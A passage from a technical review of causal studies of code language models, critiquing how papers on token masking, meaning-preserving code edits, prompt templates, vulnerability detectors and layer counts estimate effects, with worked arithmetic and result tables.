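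Both papers also adjust for code metrics, which is unnecessary because every method receives both maskings. For identifiers, the adjustment may have created the reported effect. A correlation with a two-valued treatment always has the same sign as the raw difference between the groups. For identifiers in CodeBERT, the correlation is 0.002 with the Jaccard index and 0.024 with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, so the raw differences are about zero or slightly positive. These correlations are more reliable here than the published effects, which are −0.075 and −0.039.

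Velasco and colleagues infer that the models have not learned syntactic structure with acceptable confidence, because they expected a positive effect if the models had. But the comparison only shows which tokens are harder to restore. Syntax tokens could be harder even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly, since the grammar doesn't determine whether a programmer wrote `and` or `or`.

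The control also differs from the treatment in how the masked tokens are spread. Suppose a method has 60 tokens, and masking its `for` statement hides 15 in a row, so that 13 of them have no visible neighbour on either side. If the researcher instead hides 15 tokens at random, the chance that a hidden token has both neighbours hidden is about 5% (14/59 × 13/58). A model that relied only on adjacent tokens would therefore do much worse on the `for` statement, even if it had learned nothing about loops. Velasco and colleagues attribute the difficulty of `for` statements to the other constructs inside them. Hiding random unbroken stretches of the same length would be a closer control.

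### Real patches as interventions

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, chose naturalness over specificity. They wanted to know why models trained to find security vulnerabilities do no better than simple statistics about code. They used the PrimeVul benchmark, which contains about 224,500 C and C++ functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable. They trained a classifier on 23 metrics, such as the number of local variables, the depth of loops and the number of nodes in the syntax tree. They compared detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags. The metrics classifier scored 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best language model, UniXcoder, and 4.4% for random guessing.

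To test whether the models' predictions depend on the metrics, the team looked up the commits (saved changes) before and after each function's recorded version and applied those patches. For each patch they calculated the change in the model's prediction, Δy, and the changes in the 23 metrics. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts Δy from the metric changes. Calling its prediction Δs, they measured the fit by:

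R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − mean Δy)²

R² is the share of the variation in Δy that the metric changes account for. It was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul. These models have about 125 million parameters each. R² was close to zero for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which have about 7 billion parameters each.

The result does not isolate the effect of any one metric because a patch that inserts a bounds check, like the repairs discussed earlier, changes several at once. If two metrics always rise together, the regression cannot separate their effects. In that case, a model that responds only to `if` statements would produce the same R² as one that responds only to tree nodes. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can change one metric without changing the others, and say they used real patches because artificial edits might produce unnatural code.

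The result doesn't isolate the metrics as a group either, because the patch also changes what the code does. Suppose one detector counts `if` statements and another detects that the new check prevents an overflow. Both would give a lower risk estimate after a programmer adds the check, and the change in the metrics would predict the change in output for both. The models' weak F1 scores make it less likely that they detect the fix itself, but R² doesn't rule this out. Weissberg and colleagues describe the figures as a causal dependency, probably an underestimate because the true relationship may not be linear. The figures could equally overstate the metrics' causal role, since they include any response to the patch's content that correlates with its size.

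Weissberg and colleagues suspect that the larger models rely on other simple features that the 23 metrics miss. The models' F1 scores were 18.6% and 17.1%, both below UniXcoder's, and a deeper analysis of the code should have produced better detection.

### Edits that keep the program's meaning

Another way to handle side effects is to fix the right answer in advance. If an edit changes how a program is written but not what it does, a model that understands the program should do equally well on both versions. Hooda and colleagues built such tests for four ideas: that negating a condition swaps the two branches of an `if`–`else` statement, that the order of independent statements doesn't matter, that each definition of a variable applies only to certain later uses, and that variable names don't affect what a program does.

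Hooda and colleagues started from correct solutions to problems in three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and CodeContests. They edited each solution, ran it to confirm that it still passed its tests, and cut off the original and edited versions at the same point. Ten models, including versions of Llama 2, Code Llama and PaLM 2, completed both versions, and a completion counted as correct if it passed the tests. This method requires only the model's final output. Hooda and colleagues note that earlier causal work on code models, including do_code, needed token probabilities and dealt with one predicted token at a time.

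In one example, the original code ended just after a condition containing `>`, and StarCoder completed it correctly. When the condition contained `<=` instead, StarCoder wrote the same two branches in the same order, so the program did the opposite of what it should.

The table shows the range of effects across the ten models.

| Edit | Pairs of programs | HumanEval and MBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
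| Flip `if`–`else` | 1,103 | 16–25% | 26–33% |
| Swap independent statements | 1,624 | 5–13% | 5–13% |
| Rename from a variable's second definition on | 299 | 5–22% | 18–34% |
| Replace names with random strings | 1,724 | 12–25% | 13–29% |
| Shuffle names among variables | 1,724 | 15–29% | 16–25% |

Hooda and colleagues calculate these percentages by averaging the absolute change, so a completion that becomes correct counts as much as one that becomes wrong. In the notation above, they measure (b + c)/n rather than the net change, (c − b)/n. An edit that breaks 10 answers out of 100 and repairs 10 others has an effect of 20% on their measure but doesn't change accuracy. Their measure is suitable for testing whether a model is consistent, but it doesn't support their description of the results as accuracy drops.

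The absolute change also counts random variation as an effect. Hooda and colleagues set the models to always pick the most probable token, which should make them deterministic, yet their results average ten completions per problem. If the ten can differ, running a model again on unedited code will also show an effect. For a problem that a model solves half the time, the success rates of two batches of ten completions differ by about 18 percentage points on average. Running each model twice on the original code would measure this variation.

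Swapping independent statements gives a rough estimate of the noise. The measured effect of the swap includes any noise, and for every model it is smaller than the effect of flipping `if`–`else`. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the larger effects, although different edits apply to different programs.

Comparing the two ways of renaming helps separate the effect of a name's meaning from the effect of its rarity. Shuffling reuses the names already in the program, so it introduces no rare strings, but it attaches the names to the wrong variables. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, these misleading names had a larger effect than meaningless random ones, so the models were evidently using what the names mean.

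By contrast, the `if`–`else` flip changes the operator as well as the order of the branches, and the new operator may be rarer. In StarCoder's training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` changed correctness by 16.9%, but the reverse replacement changed it by only 1.5%. The other two pairs of operators show the same asymmetry. If the model failed only because it handled branching poorly, it would fail about equally in both directions. Part of the effect therefore comes from how common the operator is in the training data, as Hooda and colleagues suggest in their discussion of memorisation.

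Other tests have been more favourable to the models. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites 2023 work by Ahmed and colleagues in which masked models could still predict code after the researchers reordered operands and branches and renamed identifiers.

### Results on more recent models

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested models released up to the end of 2025 on code with similar edits. The models had to predict what a short Python function returns for a given input, a task taken from the CRUXEval benchmark. One set of edits swapped operands or branches, converted loops, or inserted code that never runs. Another replaced every name with a common one drawn from 50 popular Python projects, because random strings would look strange.

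| Accuracy | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's performance hardly changed, and the small drop after renaming was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points under both kinds of edit, which Spiess and colleagues interpret as brittleness.

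Another of their results casts doubt on that reading. When they changed only the instructions, asking GPT-5.2 to track types and exceptions, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. With the original instructions and programs but new inputs, it scored 79.6%. Four quite different changes thus reduced its accuracy to between 76% and 80%. GPT-5.2 may have seen the benchmark in its published form, and its accuracy on unfamiliar problems of this kind may be nearer 76%. The 23-point drop would then reflect familiarity with the test rather than sensitivity to names or loops. Under the new instructions, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted exceptions in about 4% of cases, but Spiess and colleagues could not explain the other errors.

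*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports much larger drops. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested nine models on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench with five edits: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons, swapping `if`–`else` branches, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and partly unrolling loops by moving the last one or two iterations to after the loop. Partial unrolling lowered Gemini 3's score on LiveCodeBench from 100% to 29.6%. They take this drop as evidence of limited understanding of structure.

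The pattern across models points to a different cause.

| LiveCodeBench | Original | Loops unrolled | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 29.6% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 29.0% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 18.4% | 0.29 |
| Mistral | 32.6% | 10.4% | 0.32 |

All nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score. It would be odd for a model that is always right and one that is right a third of the time to lose the same proportion of their correct answers. This would happen, however, if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled and the percentages were still out of all 479. A perfect model could then score no more than about 30%, and Gemini 3 would have made almost no mistakes. This is an inference, as the paper does not state how many programs each edit applied to. If it is right, this is the error described earlier of comparing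 programs that can take the edit with all programs.

Renaming applies to almost every program, and here the large drops mostly disappear. GPT-5.2's score rose by 1.5 points and Qwen2.5-Coder's by 14, but these rises may be artefacts of the scoring. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made up to two edited versions of each program and reported the share of distinct programs with a correct prediction, so a model may have had two chances instead of one. Gemini 3's score, however, fell by 31.9 points. Spiess and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by less than one point, though they used a different benchmark and ordinary names instead of random strings.

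Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had programmers read the models' explanations for their correct answers on the original LiveCodeBench programs. The programmers judged that 55.1% of Llama 3.2's correct answers were based on flawed reasoning, compared with 0.2% each for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The authors warn that the strongest models may have been trained on the benchmark.

Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies. Together, the studies provide little evidence that the best models of late 2025 generally failed when code was rewritten without changing its meaning. They do show that editing a published benchmark tests a model's memory of the benchmark as well as its understanding of the code.

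### Training a model to ignore a feature

If an edit shows that a model relies on something irrelevant, removing that reliance should make the model work better on unfamiliar code, which gives a way to test the explanation. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023) tried this with a method called CausalVul in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*.

They first looked for spurious features, which correlate with vulnerable code in the training data but do not make code vulnerable. They suspected the names of variables and library functions. Renaming these at random had almost no effect, and CodeBERT's F1 on Devign, a set of labelled C functions, was 0.61 before and after. They then put names common in safe code into vulnerable functions, and vice versa. With the five most frequent names of each kind, F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.52 on Devign and from 0.36 to 0.21 on a second dataset,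 Big-Vul.

An average effect of "renaming" would have missed this, because the effect depends on which names the researcher chooses. Random names carry little information about vulnerability, so they neither help nor mislead the model much. Testing with misleading names shows that the model uses names, but it overstates how much names matter in ordinary code, where misleading names are less common.

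To test the effect of library functions, the team inserted calls typical of the opposite class into a block that never runs. This reduced CodeBERT's F1 on Big-Vul from 0.36 to 0.10. As a control, they inserted other code that never runs, and F1 fell only to 0.35. The control also adds length and pointless code, so the particular calls must account for nearly all of the drop.

CausalVul then uses the adjustment formula inside the model. The team trains a model in which one part of the internal representation deliberately encodes the spurious feature. To classify a function, they combine its representation with spurious features from a range of other examples and average the results:

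p(vulnerable | do(code)) = Σ p(vulnerable | code, names) p(names), summed over sets of names

Suppose a function's estimated risk is 0.9 with names typical of vulnerable code and 0.2 with names typical of safe code. If the two kinds of names are equally common, CausalVul gives 0.55 whichever names the programmer used.

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder. Detection improved by 6% on Big-Vul and 7% on Devign. On code with misleading names and calls, it improved by up to 100% for Big-Vul and 62% for Devign. On unfamiliar data, it improved by up to 200% for models trained on Big-Vul and 100% for those trained on Devign.

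The largest relative gains start from very low scores. With misleading names and calls combined, the original models' F1 on Big-Vul was between 0.05 and 0.08, so even doubled it would be far below the 0.36 to 0.38 they reach on unedited code. We would also expect a method designed to ignore certain names to resist edits to those names. The results on unfamiliar data are better evidence, because the explanation predicts them and nobody chose those data to mislead the models.

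The gain on ordinary test data is harder to explain. If names correlate with vulnerability in the test data as they do in the training data, ignoring them should lower accuracy slightly. Part of the gain may come from averaging many predictions, which often improves a classifier whatever feature is averaged over. A placebo version of CausalVul, which averages over a feature that the model doesn't use, would show how much of each gain comes from removing the names.

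In *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) address the same problem during training. Their method, CausalCode, generates edited examples that break the link between spurious features and labels, and penalises internal representations that change across the edits. They tested it on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT over four software engineering tasks, and report that it made these models more robust to adversarial attacks than earlier methods did. Both training methods have been shown to work only on models similar in size and design to CodeBERT, which are far smaller than the models programmers now use.

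## Changing the prompt

A request for code may include an instruction, a description of the task, some examples and a required output format, and a researcher can change any of these while keeping the programming problem the same. These experiments need only the model's output, so they work on commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. As with edits to code, the simplest estimate is the difference in outcome between two prompts, averaged over the same problems. Two studies of prompt templates instead used propensity scores, and the later one also used instrumental variables, although both methods are meant mainly for data in which nobody controlled the treatment.

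### Two comparisons of prompt templates

*Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced Galeras, a collection of Python methods for causal studies of language models. The researchers took the methods from commits made to popular GitHub projects in 2022, which they assumed ChatGPT had not seen in training. In their case study, ChatGPT completed 2,926 partial methods. The control prompt asked only for the completion. The first alternative also asked ChatGPT to return only code. The second gave it the function's name, the partial code and the docstring (a description inside a Python function), then asked it to remove comments and optimise the code. The outcome was Levenshtein similarity, based on the edit distance between the generated and original code. The researchers estimated that the first alternative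 lowered similarity by 5.1 percentage points and that the second raised it by 3.3.

In the 2026 prompt study discussed earlier, which introduced the CausalSE framework, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues used three similar templates on snippets from Galeras. They measured normalised edit distance, where lower is better, and averaged it over five completions per prompt. Richer prompts seemed to help in the raw data, but the causal analysis showed no significant effect. The researchers attributed the difference to properties of the snippets, such as length and complexity.

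Their own figures do not support this explanation. The table compares each alternative prompt with the control.

| Difference from control | Raw means | Stratification and weighting | Matching | Matching, random variable added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galeras similarity, first alternative | −0.05 | −0.051 | −0.037 | −0.052 |
| Galeras similarity, second alternative | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 0.033 |
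| CausalSE distance, second template | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0042 | 0.0090 |
| CausalSE distance, third template | −0.0083 | −0.0083 | −0.0098 | −0.0082 |

The raw column comes from subtracting the published means, which are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.43 in Galeras and 0.0481, 0.0571 and 0.0398 in CausalSE. Adjusting for the snippets' properties by stratification or weighting gives the same differences.

There was no confounding to remove, because each snippet appears to have received every prompt. CausalSE's 8,770 outputs are three times its roughly 2,900 snippets. Its control and second-template prompts also have the same standard deviation in word count, 42.69, which would be very unlikely if the snippets were different. The equal spread also suggests that the second template contained the same partial code as the control, although the team describes it as containing only the function's signature.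 The Galeras team also reports using one set of methods for all three prompts.

When both prompts are used on the same snippets, the propensity score is one half for every output. Weighting by the inverse of this score gives every output a weight of two, so both means stay the same.

Matching pairs each output with one from the other group, and when all the scores are equal, the choice is arbitrary. Suppose three snippets have distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 under the control and 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 under a new prompt, so the effect is 0.01 for every snippet. The mean distance under the new prompt is 0.06. If the algorithm matches all three new outputs with the third control output, the estimated effect is 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02. If it matches them with the first, the estimate is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04.

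This would also explain the last column of the table. Adding a random variable gives the snippets slightly different scores, so the partners are spread over many snippets and the estimate moves close to the raw difference in all four comparisons. The Galeras team noticed that its matching estimates were unstable. One of its placebo estimates was 298%, which is impossible for a difference between two similarities.

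CausalSE's null conclusion depends on matching, which gave p-values of 0.42 and 0.29. If these are two-sided, the standard errors are about 0.005 and 0.009. Bootstrapping the raw means gives a standard error of about 0.001 for each difference, even ignoring that the snippets are the same, which puts the differences about seven standard errors from zero. Stratification and weighting also gave p-values of 0.001. The effects are small in absolute terms, but they are a 19% increase and a 17% decrease from the control's mean distance.

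It is less clear what these effects measure. GPT-3 wrote the most under the second template and the least under the third, and mean edit distance follows the same order. Its output was about as long as the original snippets, which average 60 words, only under the third template. That template asks for code alone, so some of its advantage may come from leaving out explanatory text, since such text increases edit distance even if the code is perfect. The third template also adds the docstring, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of adding it from the effect of asking for code alone.

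Adjusting for confounders would matter if developers chose their own prompts. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) uses logistic regression to relate developers' prompts to whether ChatGPT produced usable code. Specific prompts with plenty of context were more likely to produce it, but they often described a well-defined piece of work, while other prompts opened a discussion. The kind of request is a confounder because it affects both the wording and the chance of getting code. Asking the developers to write more specific prompts might therefore help less than the regression suggests.

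### Prompt length is a consequence of the template

Longer prompts contain more information, so a researcher may want to adjust for length. But length is a consequence of the template, and adjusting for it creates a difference between the groups that was not there before. In CausalSE, the second template adds 14 words, so a 60-word prompt under it contains 14 fewer words of code than a 60-word control prompt. Suppose the template raises the distance by 0.009 and each extra word of code raises it by 0.0005. A regression that adjusts for prompt length would report:

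0.009 − 14 × 0.0005 = 0.002

Most of the effect disappears because the regression compares the template's output on shorter snippets with the control's output on longer ones.

The Galeras paper lists prompt size as a confounder, although size depends on the treatment, according to a note to one of its tables. The paper also attributes the second alternative's advantage over the first, after controlling for prompt size, purely to the information in the prompt. But the adjusted and raw differences agree, which suggests that the calculation did not adjust for size. In any case, the extra information came with extra length, so these data cannot separate their effects.

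CausalSE also uses prompt length as an instrument, although length does not influence the choice of template. Prompt length also depends partly on the length of the snippet, which affects how hard the code is to complete.

The arithmetic shows how large the resulting error can be. Let τ be the template's effect and β the increase in distance for each extra word of code. With half the outputs under each template, the variance of the treatment is 0.25, so its covariance with prompt length is 14 × 0.25 = 3.5. The variance of snippet length is 42.69², or about 1,822. The formula for a single instrument then gives:

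estimate = τ + β × 1,822 / 3.5 = τ + 521β

If τ is 0.009 and β is only 0.00025, the estimate is 0.14. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues report this value for the second template, though they may have combined several measures of length.

They report 0.14 for the third template too, even though it lowered the mean distance. An effect of 0.14 would have raised the control's mean distance from 0.048 to about 0.19, but the observed means are 0.057 and 0.040. The estimates for the third template also fail the refutation tests. The placebo estimates are about 0.035 instead of zero, and adding a random variable reduces the estimate from 0.14 to 0.036. The team calls the instrumental estimates inconclusive and suggests that the graph lacks some hidden variables, but a simpler explanation is that prompt length is not an instrument.

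### Removing and rewording parts of a prompt

The causal model in *CodeSCM* divides a prompt into four parts: the instructions in natural language, the syntax of the code, the meaning carried by the function's name, and the input–output examples. These parts affect the two latent mediators described earlier: the instructions affect the meaning of the natural language, the syntax and examples affect the meaning of the code, and the function's name affects both. Each part can also affect the generated code directly.

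To estimate the total effect of a part, the CodeSCM team removes it:

total effect = accuracy with the full prompt − accuracy without the part

One intervention removes the function's name by replacing it with `func` throughout. Another removes the syntax by deleting the function header while still mentioning the name in the instructions.

To estimate the direct effect, they change a part in a way that should preserve its meaning:

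direct effect = accuracy with the full prompt − accuracy with the part changed

The researchers put the word "DOCSTRING" before the instructions, insert code that never runs, add the prefix `func_` to the function's name, or replace each `==` in the examples with two statements using `<=` and `>=`. If the edit leaves both meanings unchanged, any change in accuracy must come through the direct path. The researchers regard such effects as spurious, because a model that relied on meaning alone would not show them.

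The experiments tested GPT-4 Turbo, WizardCoder-15B and Llama-3-8B on 164 problems from HumanEval+, 399 from a modified version of MBPP+, and 90 Python and Java tasks from CoderEval. The table shows some of the resulting drops in accuracy in percentage points. With the full prompts, the three accuracies were 81.71%, 72.68% and 53.05%.

| Part of the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval+: removed / changed | GPT-4 Turbo, MBPP+: removed / changed | WizardCoder, HumanEval+: removed / changed |
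|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 42.08 / 1.22 | 19.05 / 4.26 | 30.49 / 5.49 |
| Code syntax | 1.83 / 1.22 | 1.25 / 4.01 | 4.27 / 9.76 |
| Function name | 18.91 / 1.83 | 42.86 / 2.76 | 6.10 / 2.44 |
| Examples | 5.49 / 2.44 | 12.28 / 6.26 | 12.20 / 12.20 |

On MBPP+, removing the original function name lowered GPT-4 Turbo's performance more than removing the instructions did. The team suspects the model had memorised some of the problems. It still solved about 40% of HumanEval+ without instructions, but it could have worked out some of those tasks from the names and examples. Stronger evidence of memorisation is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original function name in 11.5% of HumanEval+ cases and 7.2% of MBPP+ cases after the researchers had replaced it.

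The direct and total effects here come from different changes to the prompt, so the direct effect is not a portion of the total effect, and subtracting one from the other would not give the effect that passes through the mediators. Inserting dead code lowered WizardCoder's score on HumanEval+ by 9.76 points, more than twice the drop from removing the syntax altogether.

Interpreting the direct effects also depends on whose reading of the prompt counts as its "meaning". Dead code does not change the meaning for a careful human reader, but it may change how the model interprets the prompt. In that case, the effect passes through the model's interpretation instead of bypassing it. The accuracy scores would be the same either way. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model to assume mastery of a concept. If the model uses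 a related concept as a result, the paper treats that concept as a mediator. If the prompt triggers the related concept directly, however, the intervention mixes two effects. Replacing one equality with two inequalities may also mix two effects, since it changes how the examples express the answer and makes them longer.

The direct effect can vary with the rewording. For WizardCoder on MBPP+, replacing each equality with two inequalities lowered accuracy by 0.75 points, while writing it as "not unequal" lowered accuracy by 3.23 points. Many of the effects also come from only a few problems. GPT-4 Turbo's drop of 2.44 points for reworded examples on HumanEval+ amounts to four problems out of 164. Even if four answers became wrong and none became right, four changes that were equally likely to go either way would all go the same way one time in eight.

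Dead code had the opposite effect on the 55 Java tasks, where it raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 18.18 points, or ten tasks. The model had been wrapping its answers in a class that it made up, and the dead code reduced this. CodeSCM ignores signs when it averages the effects of dead code, so it counts this gain as if it were a drop. Calculated this way, GPT-4 Turbo's four direct effects for syntax average 5.86 points. With the signs included, dead code raised accuracy by 3.2 points on average.

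The researchers did not account for confounders, which they leave to future work. This omission matters less than it seems because they made the same changes to every problem, so a problem's difficulty cannot have influenced which version the model received. The more doubtful assumption is that the edits leave the mediators unchanged, and adjusting for confounders would not fix that.

### Rephrasing the task

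Removing part of the prompt takes away information, whereas Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-Based Code Generation*, tried to keep the task the same and change only the style. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrase problems from APPS, a collection of Python exercises, using combinations of twelve settings. Six were instructions, such as making the text longer, shorter, more formal or more fluent, three were roles, such as a student or a programmer, and three were scenarios. GPT-Neo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 then wrote code for 6,000 data points. The team measured 255 linguistic features of each prompt and ten properties of the code, including its pass rate and its similarity to a reference solution.

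They used the DiBS algorithm to learn a causal graph in two steps, first from the rephrasing settings to the linguistic features and then from the features to the properties of the code. After they dropped uncorrelated features and unconnected nodes, each model's graph had 45 to 50 nodes and 177 to 192 arrows. They estimated effects with double machine learning, which predicts the treatment and the outcome from the confounders and then relates the two sets of prediction errors.

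For the two larger models, Ji and colleagues found that long and formal rephrasings generally made the code less similar to the reference, while short and fluent ones made it more similar. For each role and scenario, they listed the three properties of the code that changed most. Of the 18 changes listed for each model, 13 were improvements for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 15 for GPT-4. They advise users to remove redundant information and avoid making prompts longer or more formal.

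Their pilot study found a different effect of length. With ChatGPT, longer rephrasings raised the pass rate by 0.95 percentage points, and shorter ones lowered it by 0.29. These differences are small, but they show that advice based on similarity to a reference solution does not necessarily produce more working programs. Code can resemble the reference and still fail the tests, or solve the problem in another way.

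The pilot also included a control that rephrased the problem without any instruction about style. The share of identical programs among those generated from one prompt rose by 5.3 points with short rephrasings and by 2.9 points with this control. More than half of the apparent effect of brevity may therefore have come from rephrasing itself. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends such baselines generally. A researcher can change a property of a prompt through many different wordings, so the effect of "formality" has a single value only if the wording hardly matters. The effect being studied should also be larger than the effect of a harmless rewording.

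The researchers chose the rephrasings, so they could have estimated the effect of each one by comparing its results with those for the original text of the same problem. The effects of the linguistic features are harder to estimate because no one set them separately. A shorter version, for example, may have fewer words, less varied vocabulary and fewer named entities. If the effects are linear, twelve settings can separate the effects of at most twelve features, even if the settings affect the code only through those features. The graphs contain at least 23 features, so the estimates from them depend heavily on the learned arrows.

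Ji and colleagues checked the graphs by using them to predict the properties of the code. For most properties, the predictions explained more than 80% of the variation. But a graph can predict well and still have the wrong arrows. In their introductory example, the difficulty of a problem determines the quality of the prompt, and both determine the quality of the code. A model that left out the prompt's effect could still predict the code's quality perfectly from difficulty alone.

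A better test used the graphs to choose new combinations of rephrasings. For GPT-4, the chosen combination raised the code's similarity to the reference by 0.075, compared with 0.045 for the best single rephrasing. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gains were 0.053 and 0.024. For GPT-Neo, both choices made the code less similar to the reference than the original prompt did. The improvements for the larger models suggest that the graphs contain useful information about interventions. A comparison with randomly chosen combinations would show how much of the gain came from the graphs rather than from combining instructions.

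### Combining instructions

Changing one part of a prompt at a time can miss effects that depend on another part. Suppose either the instructions or the function's name is enough to identify a task. Removing only one would barely lower accuracy, but removing both would lower it a great deal. A factorial experiment tests every combination of parts, so it can separate each part's effect from the interactions between them.

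Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, varied three things at three levels each: the output format (free, JSON or XML), the persona assigned to the model (none, developer or senior expert), and the urgency of the request (none, moderate or extreme). They gave the 164 HumanEval+ problems to five OpenAI models under all 27 combinations. For each combination of three constraints, they defined the interaction as:

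interaction = actual accuracy − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

The three effects come from prompts with a single constraint. For GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency, the formula predicted an accuracy of 85.4%, but the actual accuracy was 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 points. GPT-4o-mini fell short of the prediction on all eight combinations of three constraints, by 7.6 points on average. The average interaction was −4.2 points for GPT-4o and slightly positive for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that, in some model families, instructions that are harmless alone can cause large losses in accuracy when combined.

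However, these losses are relative to the prediction. GPT-4o-mini scored 73.8% with no constraints, and with the worst combination of three it solved only one fewer problem out of 164. The other combinations of three scored between 73.2% and 84.8%, and for GPT-4o none of the eight scored below the plain prompt. Judging from the published predictions, GPT-4o-mini's lowest score under any prompt, 70.1%, appears to come from the developer persona alone. The results therefore show that the gains from separate instructions are not additive, but they do not show that combining instructions makes these models perform much worse than a plain request does.

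The formula also magnifies errors in the baseline. Each single effect is the accuracy under one constraint minus the baseline, so substituting these differences gives:

interaction = actual accuracy − (format only + persona only + urgency only) + 2 × baseline

If the baseline happens to be 3 points too low, every interaction for that model will be 6 points too low. The eight results for GPT-4o-mini share one baseline, so they are not independent confirmations. This is a particular concern because the plain prompt's accuracy comes from one answer per problem on a small benchmark.

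The effect of the system prompt, which sets general instructions before the user's request, can depend on the rest of the input. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on Java tasks. With retrieved examples in the prompt, the model solved 26.09% of the tasks under a basic system prompt and 40.87% under a more detailed one. The detailed prompt is also longer, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

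### Length and content in a 2026 experiment

A researcher can separate the effect of a prompt's length from that of its content by lengthening the prompt without adding anything new. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) included such a control in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and six large open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The models worked as agents that could read files, edit code and run tests, and their 24 tasks had hidden tests. Weinberger and Hozez fixed their hypotheses and prompts in advance. Nine of the 18 prompt versions kept the objective, the acceptance criteria and the test command word for word.

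Asking an agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 across the six open-weight models. Asking it to think deeply multiplied the number by 1.6 to 2.2. Repeating the task at greater length left the number about the same. The increases therefore came from what the instructions asked the agent to do, not from the length of the prompt.

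The additional reasoning did not produce more correct solutions. In a separate test, agents succeeded in 95.2% of runs when the prompt asked for several approaches and 96.5% when it did not. An early analysis suggested that the request gave a gain of 4.8 points on hard combinations of task and model, but this fell to 0.4 points when the researchers checked it on other runs. Some combinations had probably looked hard only because their baseline runs went badly by chance, so they would appear to improve under any prompt.

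With success rates this high, the experiment could not detect gains below about 2.8 points, and it included few tasks where the choice of software design mattered. In a follow-up, the researchers told the agent to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. This worked on well-specified tasks, but on an ambiguous one the agent failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because it did not consult a file that contained the missing requirements. Under the ordinary prompt, it failed in none of five runs.

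## Changing the model: layers, units, training data and decoding

A researcher only has to rerun the same model to test an edited program or prompt, but testing a different number of layers or different training data requires training another model. Palacio and colleagues say that one reason to use causal graphs is that training hundreds of models to try out treatments is impractical. Their own hyperparameter cases compare only three networks at a time, and this small number turns out to matter more than any confounder.

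### Layers and units in do_code

The layer cases compare GPT-2 models with 6, 12 and 24 layers, and GRUs with 1, 2 and 3 layers. The effects in the table are regression slopes. The last row covers the "extra" category, which contains tokens that fit none of the other nine categories.

| Outcome | GRU: correlation | GRU: effect | GPT-2: correlation | GPT-2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | −0.093 | −0.0058 | −0.485 | −0.0124 |
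| Probability of block tokens | −0.102 | −0.0106 | 0.725 | 0.0180 |
| Probability of extra tokens | 0.092 | 0.0146 | 0.606 | 0.0145 |

In the published version of their paper, Palacio and colleagues conclude that strong correlations and near-zero causal effects for GPT-2's token probabilities "demonstrate the presence of confounding bias". They suggest that the size of the methods is the likely confounder. In the earlier version, they reported the same figures but wrote that Transformers (the family that includes GPT-2) showed an appreciable correlation and causation between layers and loss.

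But method size cannot be a confounder here, because the researchers chose the layer counts. Adjusting for size also leaves the regression slope unchanged if every model ran on the same methods.

The mismatch has a simpler source. Without confounding, the slope b and the correlation r are related by:

b = r × sd(Y) / sd(T)

Here sd is the standard deviation. A correlation has no units, while a slope is the change in the outcome for one unit of the treatment. Counting layers in pairs would have doubled the slope and left the correlation unchanged.

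The last row of the table shows this in the team's own results. The slopes for extra tokens are almost identical, at 0.0146 for the GRUs and 0.0145 for GPT-2, but the correlations are 0.092 and 0.606 respectively. The GPT-2 models range over 18 layers and the GRUs over two, so the same slope accounts for much more of the variation in GPT-2. By the team's reasoning, the GPT-2 result would be confounded and the GRU result would not, even though the estimated effects are almost the same.

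### How large the effect of layers is

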